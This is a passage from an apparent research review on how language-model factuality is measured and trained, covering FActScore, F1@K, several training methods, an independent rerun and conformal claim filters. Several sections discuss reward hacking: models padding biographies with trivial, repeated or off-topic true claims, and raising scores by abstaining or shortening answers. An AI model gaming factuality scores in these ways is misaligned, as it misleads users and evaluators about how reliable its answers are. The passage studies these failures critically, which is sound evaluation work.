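The 97% requirement is also a choice of operating point. The untuned entropy threshold removed 42% of Mistral-7B's confident errors along with 16.5% of its right answers, which a cautious operator might accept. In the five instruction-tuned models of the main experiment, wrong answers given at least 95% probability made up only 5% to 16% of all errors, and filters may do much better on the rest.

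Huang and colleagues argue that the remedy has to come in training. They modified DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, by capping how far it pushes the two apart. After eight passes through the data, their Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors, 35.3% fewer than the 2,409 under standard DPO. But the model had made only 1,615 before either kind of training, so most of the reduction came from avoiding confident errors that standard DPO added. Overall accuracy was 47.6%, against 47.8% at the start, so compared with the original model, the modified training made a few wrong answers less confident but didn't reduce their number.

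## Precision against the number of claims in long answers

A test made of short questions has a fixed length, so an evaluator can always count how many questions a model skipped. A biography can contain any number of claims, and if the model leaves out a doubtful date, the results show no abstention. Evaluators therefore have to use the number of claims in place of coverage.

### From a biography to a list of claims

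In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set the pattern that most later evaluations follow. They asked models for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into short claims, each containing one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the list. Whole sentences would have been too coarse, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A second group of annotators compared each claim with English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant.

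A biography's score is the share of its claims that are supported, and a model's FActScore is the average score of the biographies it writes. Irrelevant claims count against the model. The average excludes abstentions, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people, whose biographies contain far more errors.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography. Min and colleagues therefore built an automatic version, in which one language model splits the text into claims and another checks each claim against retrieved Wikipedia passages. The best variant for each model they checked came within two points of the human score. VeriScore, a later, similar tool, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia.

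Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, of which 12 are supported, so its precision is 60%. An editor then cuts 12 doubtful claims, 7 of them wrong and 5 right. Of the 8 that remain, 7 are supported, so precision rises to 87.5%. The editor has chosen well, because random cuts would have left precision at 60% on average. But the reader has lost five true claims, and precision doesn't measure that loss. Deleting a claim raises expected precision whenever its chance of being right is below the answer's current precision, even if the claim is more likely true than false.

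A model can get much the same effect by stopping early. In all three systems that Min and colleagues checked by hand, claims near the end of a biography were wrong more often than claims near the beginning. They suggest that the facts people usually put first, such as nationality and profession, are also the most common in training data, and that early errors lead to later ones. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) also finds that precision gradually falls as responses get longer.

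### F1@K and the price of a missing claim

One way to penalize short answers is to decide in advance how many supported claims a full answer should contain. F1@K, which researchers introduced in 2024 together with a question set called LongFact, calls this number K. If an answer makes T claims and S of them are supported, then

precision = S / T

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

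With K = 20, the original answer above has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 12/20, or 0.60, so its F1@20 is 0.60. The edited answer has a precision of 0.875 but a recall of only 7/20, or 0.35, so its F1@20 is 0.50, lower than that of the longer original, which contains eight errors.

When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (T + K). This is the F-score from SimpleQA with K in place of the number of questions. It has the same loophole, because adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being right exceeds half the current score.

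| K | Original answer (12 of 20 supported) | Edited answer (7 of 8 supported) | Chance of being right above which another claim helps the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.78 | about 60% |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 30% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 10% |

K therefore determines how much precision an answer can lose for added detail without lowering its score. At K = 10, the original already has all the supported claims it needs, so more claims help only if they are more reliable than the existing ones. At K = 100, it would gain from adding claims that are nearly all false. *FactAlign* (2024) reports F1@100 as its main measure and tells models to give as many details and examples as possible. That instruction suits the measure, but few people who ask a chatbot about an object or a person want a hundred facts.

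VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims extracted from answers to a given dataset. Chen and colleagues object that a good answer could contain more claims than this, and that VeriScore's recall can exceed 1. They report the number of supported claims instead. This lets readers decide how to weigh precision against the number of claims, which seems right when they want different things.

### Early reports that printed the counts

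Min and colleagues published the abstention rate and the average number of claims beside every FActScore, and recommended that others do the same. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 wrote biographies for 88% of 500 people, averaging 61 claims each, while ChatGPT wrote them for 84%, averaging 37. GPT-4 therefore produced about 1.7 times as many claims for the same list of names.

The gap was larger between two small open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both with a precision of around 40%. Alpaca never abstained but made only 17 claims per biography. Vicuna abstained on 9% of people and made 46 claims about each of the others.

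*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports correct and incorrect claims separately. Its method, FactTune, samples several answers to each prompt, estimates how truthful each one is, and trains the model with DPO to prefer the more truthful answer in each pair. One version estimates truthfulness by checking claims against Wikipedia. The other turns each claim into a question, asks a model that question 20 times, and measures confidence by the share of responses that give the most common answer. The table gives the average number of claims per biography.

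| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 7B before FactTune | 13.8 | 12.2 | 57% |
| with Wikipedia checks | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81% |
| with model confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78% |
| Llama-2 7B before FactTune | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70% |
| with Wikipedia checks | 17.1 | 2.0 | 90% |
| with model confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 85% |

For Llama-1, the two versions of FactTune have almost the same precision but different claim counts. Training on Wikipedia checks removed more than eight errors per biography and added one correct claim, which deletion alone could not do. Training on model confidence removed slightly more errors, but it also removed three correct claims, nearly a quarter of the correct total. Selectively deleting about 12 claims from each original biography, three quarters of them wrong, could have produced the same result.

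The paper's main comparison is with Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own chat version of the model. FactTune with Wikipedia checks had a 58% lower share of wrong claims than Llama-2-Chat in biographies and a 40% lower share in answers to medical questions. Some of the improvement in biographies came from making fewer claims, since the number of correct claims fell from 19.0 to 17.1. In the medical answers, correct claims rose from 9.6 to 12.5 while errors fell, so the model improved on both axes.

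A model trained and tested on the same automatic score can learn to exploit the score's mistakes. Tian and colleagues therefore had people check some of the answers, and they estimated that Llama-1's accuracy in biographies rose from 58% to 85% after this training.

### A reward with three terms

By 2025 developers were training models to reason at length, which often made their long answers less reliable. Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of long-answer questions. QwQ-32B had a precision of 38% and gave 27 supported claims per answer, while Qwen 2.5 32B had a precision of 51% and gave 22. DeepSeek-R1 had both lower precision and fewer supported claims than DeepSeek-V3.

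They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason about facts. In the first stage, supervised tuning, the model wrote ten responses to each training question and was trained on the one with the highest precision. The second stage used either DPO on pairs of responses of similar length or online reinforcement learning on responses the model generated during training. GPT-4o judged whether each final answer was better than the original model's.

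| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Answers preferred to the original's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Supervised tuning, then online reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Supervised tuning raised precision by 10.9 points but cut detail by more than 25%. This is expected from picking the most precise of ten responses, because responses with fewer false statements tend to be shorter. Whether it counts as progress under F1@K depends on K. Estimated roughly from the averages, F1@20 is higher for the tuned model (0.68 against 0.62), while F1@100 is higher for the original (0.31 against 0.27).

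Online reinforcement learning raised precision by 23.1 points and the number of supported claims by 23%, so there is no need to weigh one against the other. Filtering alone could not have increased the number of supported claims, because even a perfect filter on the original model's answers would leave only the 23.5 already there. The 23% may be slightly too high, because the original model's results on the six question sets average 24.1 supported claims rather than the published 23.5, which would make the gain about 20%.

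The gain in detail was also uneven. On LongFact, precision rose from 60% to 79%, but supported claims rose only from 36.8 to 37.2. On Factory-Hard, a set of questions chosen for their difficulty, supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no human evaluators checked these results.

The reward for an answer with F supported claims out of T is

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B

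B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. This also slightly favours detail, since a single correct claim gives 0.5 and fifty correct claims give 0.98.

The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. Its weight λ determines how likely to be right a claim should be before the model adds it. If an answer has 29 supported claims out of 40 and the preference verdict stays the same, then with λ = 0, another claim raises the expected reward only if it has more than about a 71% chance of being right. With λ = 0.1 and natural logarithms, the threshold is about 62%.

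The third term guards against answers that are true but irrelevant. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It wrote that he was an immigration attorney and then filled the answer with correct facts about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues tried several combinations of the weights, all after the same supervised tuning.

| λ (detail) | μ (preference) | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Answers preferred to the original's |
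|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The headline model, in the third row, has λ = 0, so its extra detail arose without any explicit reward for detail. Rewarding precision alone gave about as many supported claims, although Chen and colleagues introduce the detail term partly because precision-only rewards had shortened answers in their experiments. The slight bonus from the +1 and the low starting point after supervised tuning may each explain some of this.

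With the preference term in place, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 added 11.4 supported claims and 4.2 unsupported ones, leaving precision almost unchanged. The answers therefore contained more supported claims at similar precision, but GPT-4o preferred them to the original model's less than half the time. This mismatch is clearest in the second row, where the model has the highest precision in the table and more supported claims than the headline model. GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37% of the time, because the model had added true general statements with little bearing on the question.

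### When training shortens the answers

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported precision and claim counts in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* for a stricter reward, given only if every claim in an answer is supported. A single error loses as much reward as ten, so each doubtful claim is a large risk. They also subtract a penalty for answers with little content, but it is small by comparison.

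On LongFact, a trained version of Qwen3-4B that summarizes its reasoning before answering raised precision from 89.9% to 97.3%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 14.7. These figures imply 20.3 right and 2.3 wrong claims per answer before training, and 14.3 right and 0.4 wrong afterwards, a loss of six true claims to remove two false ones. Random deletion would have removed fewer errors for the same loss of true claims, so the omissions were selective, but many readers would prefer the longer answer.

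On biographies, however, the same model's correct claims rose from 4.8 to 6.1 and its wrong claims fell from 11.8 to 1.9, even though it abstained on about 30% of people. When a model knows little about its subjects, most of the claims it stops making are false.

Wang and colleagues also report the share of responses without errors, counting a response with no claims as correct. On the biographies, this share rose from 5% to 44%. The model abstained on roughly 30% of the biographies, so most of that 44% probably came from abstentions.

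They tried to restore the lost detail by rewarding the number of claims in an answer relative to the number in the untrained model's answer. The answers got longer, but this approach had the lowest accuracy of the three they compared on all three benchmarks. This may be partly because the reward counts all claims, right or wrong, while Chen and colleagues' detail term counts only supported ones.

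### Requesting a level of factuality

Each training run so far produces a model with one balance between precision and detail. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) want to let users set that balance by adding an instruction, such as to output only information the model is 90% confident in.

To make training examples, Gong and colleagues had Mistral-7B write a biography and GPT-4 split it into claims. They used Mistral-7B's P(True) for each claim as its confidence score. They then deleted claims one by one, starting with the least confident, until the rest reached the requested precision, and GPT-4 joined those claims into a paragraph. Repeating this for targets from 10% to 100% gave about 3,300 examples, on which they fine-tuned Mistral-7B. The model should learn to leave out its least certain claims without a separate filter.

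They tested it on 183 other people. The table shows what share of biographies reached the requested precision.

| Requested precision | No instruction | Instruction only | Instruction and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.6% |

The trained model, unlike the untrained one, responds to the instruction, but not reliably. More than four in five biographies miss an 80% precision target. A biography with no errors also meets that target, so a user who needs 80% precision would succeed more often by asking for 100%, though the text would be shorter.

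Gong and colleagues plot factuality against the number of claims and find that the trained model's curve generally lies outside that of the untrained model with the same instruction, though they describe the gap as small. Their count includes wrong claims as well as right ones, so it would favor a wordy system unless the systems being compared have the same precision.

Untrained Mistral-7B is a weak baseline. It hardly changes its precision in response to the instruction, so its points don't show how much detail it could keep at each level of precision. Gong and colleagues could have built a stronger baseline by deleting the least confident claims from the untrained model's test answers, using the same confidence scores that they used to make the training data. They acknowledge that such filters exist, including some with statistical guarantees, but object that filtering takes more computation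 and can make the text less fluent. Both objections may be true, but they don't affect which method keeps more true claims at a given precision. The experiment shows that training can partly teach a model to follow a requested level of precision, but it doesn't show whether the trained model is better than a filter.

### Trivial and repeated claims

If each supported claim adds to the score, a model has an incentive to pad its answer with obvious or repeated claims. It can earn credit for saying that Joe Biden is a human, and again for saying that he is a person. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained two models to write biographies full of such statements. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, reached a FActScore of 82% with obvious statements, while Mistral-7B scored 54% writing normally.

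Their remedy, also called CORE, selects which claims to count before anyone checks them. It first discards claims that don't follow from the sentence they came from. If one claim implies another, such as "he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11" and "he was a pilot", it counts only one of the two. Among the permitted combinations, it picks the one with the highest total weight, where the weight of claim c is

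w(c) = −log P(c | basic facts)

The basic facts are true of anyone in a biography, such as that the person exists and breathes. A claim that is 99% likely given those facts has a weight of 0.01, and one that is 5% likely has a weight of 3.0. CORE drops claims that the basic facts imply. It can also give the claims in an irrelevant sentence zero weight, so the paragraphs on immigration law would not count.

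With CORE, GPT-2's score fell from 82% to under 1%. Mistral-7B's score fell from 83% to 36% when it wrote obvious statements and from 78% to 22% when it repeated itself, but only from 54% to 50% on its normal biographies. Ordinary answers can lose more. On medical questions, the normal score fell from 83% to 71%.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then added trivial sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies got a higher FActScore than the originals, but this never happened with CORE.

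CORE depends on language models to judge which claims imply others and how surprising each one is, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that it prevents all gaming. It also leaves the related problem of vagueness. In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) give the example of Barack Obama's birthplace, for which "the United States", "Honolulu" and the name of the hospital are all correct. They train models on short questions with a reward of 1 for the most specific correct answer, 1/√2 for the next level, 1/√3 for the third, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. A model that is certain of the country (the third level) should therefore name the hospital only if it is at least 79% sure.

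CORE does not penalize brevity either, so an evaluator who uses it also needs to report how many of the selected claims were supported. The training studies above did not exclude trivial or repeated claims from their counts, as CORE does, so their gains in detail may be partly padding.

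## An independent rerun of five factuality-training methods

Most of the training results so far come from the teams that devised the methods, each using its own model, questions and grader. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) report the first independent rerun of five such methods. They repeated each method in its original setup, as closely as the released material allowed. They then applied each one to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and ran the same tests on the resulting models. None of the five papers' results replicated in full, and on the shared tests the trained models were almost never significantly better than the original model.

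### What each method rewards

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2 7B write biographies with and without retrieved documents. The documents raised the share of supported claims from 39% to 55%. Yet a model trained on the biographies written with documents scored 36%, slightly below the 38% of a model trained on those written without them. Lin and colleagues conclude that training a model on facts that are new to it encourages hallucination. FLAME therefore trains the model on its own answers to factual requests, then uses DPO to favour answers with a higher share of supported claims. A second set of preferences rewards following instructions.

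*FactAlign* labels whole answers and single sentences as good or bad and trains on the labels. A sentence is good if all its claims are supported. An answer is good if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75, so even an answer with no errors needs more than 60 supported claims.

In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) train reasoning models on short questions. In the current version, a right answer earns 2 points, an abstention 1 and a wrong answer −1. A wrong answer can recover up to 1 point if the reasoning contains supported facts. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, or one half with full credit for the reasoning. A model that gets a few percent of SimpleQA right should abstain on nearly all of it.

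Amatya and colleagues call Chen and colleagues' method FactGRPO. Its reward is mainly claim precision, with a small bonus if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's.

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses short questions, and samples six answers to each training question. The model counts as "having" the knowledge if any answer is right, and as "honest" if all six mean the same thing. The method writes the resulting state into the prompt in words, trains the model on the short reference answer, and then applies reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 for a correct answer plus a term between −2 and +2 that depends on the state. Because the state is set per question, this term is the same for every answer to that question and can't favour one over another. An abstention earns nothing for correctness.

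### The gains in their original setups

For FLAME, Amatya and colleagues retrained four versions of Llama-2 70B. Lin and colleagues had reported a biography precision of 47.9% for FLAME and 42.3% for standard training, a gain of 5.6 points. The rerun gave 54.2% and 51.6%, a gain of 2.6 points. Most of that gain came from avoiding a loss, since the standard DPO stage lowered precision by 2.3 points and FLAME was only 0.3 points better than the model before that stage. The rerun also did not support the claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness. A judge preferred FLAME's answers to the standard model's in 37.7% of comparisons, against a published 51.2%, though the rerun had to use a newer judge and different reward models.

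*FactAlign*'s largest published gain, a 25-point rise in F1@100, came mainly from making more claims per answer, which that metric favours. Its 2-billion-parameter Gemma model went from 67 to 135 claims per answer, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. These averages imply about twice as many supported claims and nearly twice as many unsupported ones. When Amatya and colleagues retrained the model, F1@100 fell by 2.6 points. They had left out the general-purpose training data, and *FactAlign*'s own experiment without that data had also shown a slight fall.

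The released *FactAlign* model, a version of Llama-3 8B, did much better. On 190 questions it made 45.2 claims per answer, compared with 46.0 for its starting model. Supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. F1@100 rose by 2.7 points, a statistically significant gain, and by 3.1 points when Wikipedia replaced web search as the evidence. This is the rerun's clearest improvement on both axes, and deleting claims could not have produced it.

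KnowRL's released model showed a larger gain in the rerun than its paper had reported. Ren and colleagues reported that SimpleQA accuracy rose from 1.92% to 4.56%, while Amatya and colleagues measured a rise from 2.00% to 5.71% on 500 questions. But this score measures accuracy only on the questions the model attempted.

| 500 SimpleQA questions | Starting model | KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 9 | 2 |
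| Wrong | 440 | 33 |
| Unattempted | 51 | 465 |
| Attempted accuracy | 2.00% | 5.71% |

The improvement is based on two correct answers. A random selection of 35 of the starting model's 449 answers would include at least two correct ones about 15% of the time.

The current version of KnowRL reports wrong and unattempted shares, so its own runs can be checked in the same way. In one of them, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 78.0% to 57.7% of all questions and abstentions rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. Right answers stayed at 1.7%, or five of 300 questions. Ren and colleagues also averaged five runs for each of two models on SimpleQA and its Chinese counterpart. Attempted accuracy fell in three of the four model-benchmark pairs. For the Skywork model on SimpleQA, it fell from 7.5% to 7.3%, so random abstention would have done as well.

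Ren and colleagues interpret the abstentions as a sign that the model has learned where its knowledge ends. They note that scores on science and mathematics tests held steady or improved, so the model had not simply stopped attempting questions. This addresses the worry that training damaged the model's reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model abstains on the right factual questions, and the attempted accuracies suggest that it mostly doesn't. When Ren and colleagues changed the reward for abstaining from +1 to −1, the share of wrong answers returned to 78.7%.

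Amatya and colleagues' own KnowRL runs were unstable. Abstention reached 97% to 100% by the end of training when they used the learning rate in the released code or skipped the initial supervised stage. It stayed near 0.2% on the training questions when they used the paper's learning rate and kept the supervised stage. This gap is far larger than any accuracy difference the paper reports.

In the rerun, FactGRPO raised precision slightly but reduced the number of supported claims. On biographies, precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of factual requests, precision rose from 61.9% to 64.7% and supported claims fell from 20.0 to 18.1. Chen and colleagues had reported precision gains of about 20 points on both sets, but Amatya and colleagues trained for only 400 steps, about a tenth as many as in the original, and predicted beforehand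 that the gain would be far smaller.

The rerun of FAITH included every component except the last, which corrects answers using retrieved documents. Reinforcement learning added 0.33 points of precision on average, compared with a published 1.20 for the same stage and about 10 for the full system. Precision here means the share of right answers among questions that a separate estimator classes as known. The rebuilt model almost never abstained, although the estimator classed 17% to 56% of questions as unknown, depending on the test set. The model was more than twice as likely to answer correctly when a question was classed as known, so an operator could have used the estimator as a filter, but FAITH's training gave the model no incentive to do so itself.

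### The same model and the same questions

The shared benchmark used GPT-4o to grade short answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The counts of right and wrong answers below are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unattempted | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34 | 154 | 812 | 18.1% |
| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | 21.5% |
| FactAlign | 32 | 155 | 813 | 17.1% |
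| KnowRL | 32 | 146 | 822 | 18.0% |
| FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 | 8.9% |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | 4.9% |

FLAME has the highest attempted accuracy, which Amatya and colleagues correctly attribute to its declining more often. But it may have declined selectively, on questions it was more likely to get wrong. Random abstention to the same coverage would have left about 27 right answers, and FLAME had 32. With so few right answers, the difference could be luck, and nobody has compared FLAME with a filter on the untrained model at that coverage.

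FactGRPO and FAITH had the opposite effect. FactGRPO gave 18 more right answers and 380 more wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy was 18 points lower with FactGRPO than with the untrained model, and 25 points lower with FAITH. The other three methods stayed within 2 points of the untrained model.

Nearly all of these changes appeared during the supervised stage, before the model had received any reward. Reinforcement learning or preference training then changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points on either test. Amatya and colleagues infer that the choice between the two matters little, but with changes this small, their experiment could hardly have detected a difference.

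The rerun scored long answers using VeriScore with web search. A language model also judged whether each claim was relevant to the request. In the last two columns, supported but irrelevant claims earn no credit.

| Biographies | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision, relevant only | F1@20, relevant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
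| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

FAITH has the best precision because it writes very little. Training on short reference answers cut its average biography from 274 words to 3. Its precision on Alpaca-Fact was 10% only because answers with no claims score zero. Excluding those answers would raise it to 78%, above the untrained model's 62%.

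It's debatable whether this is a fair test of FAITH. Amatya and colleagues argue that the FAITH paper presents it as a general method for factuality. But in that paper, Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers, and all four of their test sets consist of short questions. The result shows that the training ruins long answers, which matters to anyone deploying it, but doesn't contradict the published scores.

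FactGRPO made the only other significant gain in this comparison, raising F1@20 from 0.325 to 0.342. The gain is small, and it isn't an improvement on both axes, because the number of relevant supported claims fell from 10.6 to 9.0. It was also no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues raised K from 20 to 23.

### True claims about something else

When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model said it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil and named some famous ones. That answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision part of the reward. When asked about the New Zealander Rangi Te Kanawa, the model described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead and scored 0.67. Both answers came from a first run whose reward left out the judge's preference. A second run included it and produced almost identical results,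 because the preference contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its reward without doing the intended task. They show that the reward rises with the number of irrelevant true claims, so the incentive exists, but the evidence that training taught the model to exploit it is weaker. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained such claims, at the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for the four methods that write long answers. Removing credit for irrelevant claims lowered FactGRPO's biography precision by 4 points and the untrained model's by 7. On Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO lost more than the untrained model, 15 points compared with 13. FactGRPO's average reward also hardly rose during training, from 0.704 to 0.718, so there was little sign that it had learned to raise the reward by any means.

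### How the scores depend on the grader

Differences in measurement were often larger than differences between models. Chen and colleagues measured a biography precision of 25.9% for untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while Amatya and colleagues measured 35.8%. Even two scoring runs on the same answers extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time.

Changing only K lowered the untrained model's F1@K on biographies from 0.442 at K = 5 to 0.331 at K = 29. FactGRPO's first run scored higher than that model at all five values of K tested, but by at most about 0.03.

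The source of evidence matters even more. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the untrained model's precision fell from 35% to 14%. FLAME and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was significant. According to the paper's summary, no method significantly beats the untrained model apart from a small gain and an artifact. This is therefore true with web evidence but not with Wikipedia.

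For short answers, replacing GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the grader changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades. Accuracy rose for every model, but the large losses of FactGRPO and FAITH remained.

A change that shifts every model's score by a similar amount does little harm to a comparison if everyone uses the same grader, though it makes scores from different papers incomparable. The switch to Wikipedia is more troubling because it changed which models scored higher.

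Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic grades. Their judgments of whether web evidence supported a claim agreed 78% of the time, and VeriScore matched 84% of the judgments they agreed on. They confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels, so the precision figures are probably too low. They also confirmed 99% of the "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones, so the relevance filter removed many claims it should have kept. Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 items weren't factual claims.

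### What the missing gains can rule out

In the common benchmark, the researchers ran each method's training once, with one random seed, on an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained only small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters, whereas Chen and colleagues had updated the whole model. In the original-setup rerun, FAITH's reinforcement learning covered about a fifth of one pass through its data. Longer or fuller training might have produced gains that did not appear in these runs.

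FLAME was also tested at a disadvantage. Its central idea is that a model should learn from its own text, but on the common benchmark it learned from human responses and answers by Llama-2 70B. Lin and colleagues themselves say such text could encourage false statements, so the result is weak evidence about FLAME as they designed it.

The size of the tests also limits the conclusion. The untrained model got 34 answers right on SimpleQA, and even FactGRPO's 52 was not a statistically significant improvement. The long-answer tests were more sensitive. They could detect a difference of 0.017 in F1@20, and a 20-point gain in precision would have been obvious. It is reasonable to conclude that these methods, applied briefly to this model, don't come close to their largest published gains. The rerun doesn't show whether FactGRPO's published gain would reappear after ten times as much training.

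The two released models are better evidence about the original claims because the methods' own developers trained them. On that evidence, KnowRL's gain on SimpleQA came mostly from abstention, while *FactAlign*'s was real but much smaller than the one reported for its Gemma model.

Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five groups about discrepancies between their papers and released code, but only the FAITH group replied before the rerun paper was finished. It supplied the data for the missing retrieval component and confirmed that its settings for Llama-3 were lost. The FLAME group never released its code or reward models, so no outsider can repeat that experiment exactly.

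## Filters that reach high factuality by deleting claims

A claim filter edits a model's answers by deleting the claims most likely to be wrong, whereas the methods in the rerun change the model itself. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to set such a filter so that a chosen share of answers, say 90%, contain no unsupported claims. They call this conformal factuality, after conformal prediction, a statistical technique for putting guarantees on the output of any model. The guarantee holds no matter how poor the model is, because an answer with no claims left counts as a success.

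### Choosing the threshold

The system first splits an answer into claims and gives each one a confidence score. In the version that worked best, Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and counted how often the new answers supported each claim.

They then used n calibration questions whose answers they had checked by hand. For each calibration answer i, they found the lowest threshold rᵢ above which every claim is supported, which is the highest score of any unsupported claim. They sorted these n values and used the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold q, where α is the share of failures they would tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new answer, the filter deletes every claim that scores below q, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a paragraph.

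Suppose there are nine calibration answers, with r values of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, and the target is 80%. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth value, 0.70. If a new question comes from the same source as the other nine, its r is equally likely to fall in any of the ten gaps before, between and after the nine values. In eight of those cases, r is below 0.70, so the filter removes every unsupported claim.

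In symbols, the guarantee is

Pr(Y* ⇒ F(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is a new question, F(X) is the filtered answer, Y* is the reference information and ⇒ means "entails". This is a stricter standard than claim precision, because an answer with 19 supported claims and one unsupported claim fails.

The probability is an average over questions and over possible calibration sets. It doesn't apply to each question separately, so a filter could meet a 90% target overall while failing on most questions about obscure people. A particular calibration set can also produce a filter that falls short of the target. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 questions into halves for calibration and testing, the share of successful answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, though some of that variation comes from testing on only 25 answers. If users start asking different kinds of questions,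 the guarantee no longer applies.

### Why an empty answer succeeds

An answer with no claims contains no unsupported claims, so the reference information trivially entails it. The proof depends on this convention because, without it, an answer whose claims were all false would have no safe threshold, and no filter could provide a guarantee.

The convention also means that the guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are random numbers. Poor scores only make the filter delete more. With 30 calibration answers and a 99% target, the formula gives position 31 in a list of 30, so the filter can meet the target only by deleting everything.

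In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 wrote a one-paragraph biography of the athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera, with his birthplace, medals and personal best in the high jump. After filtering, the answer said only that the model was uncertain and recommended a search engine. On SimpleQA this would be an abstention, but Mohri and Hashimoto count it as a factual answer.

Mohri and Hashimoto recognised that a filtered answer could be uninformative or empty, so they plotted factuality against the share of claims removed. This was a good early example of joint reporting, with a whole curve for each confidence score alongside curves for random deletion and for a perfect score. With the five-sample score, filtering raised the share of fully supported biographies from about 25% to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, removing about a quarter of the claims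 raised factuality by about 15 points. On mathematics problems, removing only about a tenth produced a similar gain.

The filter removed half the claims on average, which could mean that every biography lost half its claims or that half the biographies lost all of them. At the 80% target, most biographies lost about half, so the filter was mostly trimming answers rather than emptying them.

### Measures that leave out the empty answers

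Later studies applied the filter to retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model receives documents along with the question. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual measure, the share of filtered answers with no false claims, rises when a filter deletes every claim in an answer. They propose four other measures. Suppose a filter processes N answers, of which U₀ contain enough correct information to answer the question. After filtering, K answers keep at least one claim, S of those K are fully supported, and U answers still contain enough correct information to answer the question.

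- The usual measure, empirical factuality, is (N − K + S) / N.
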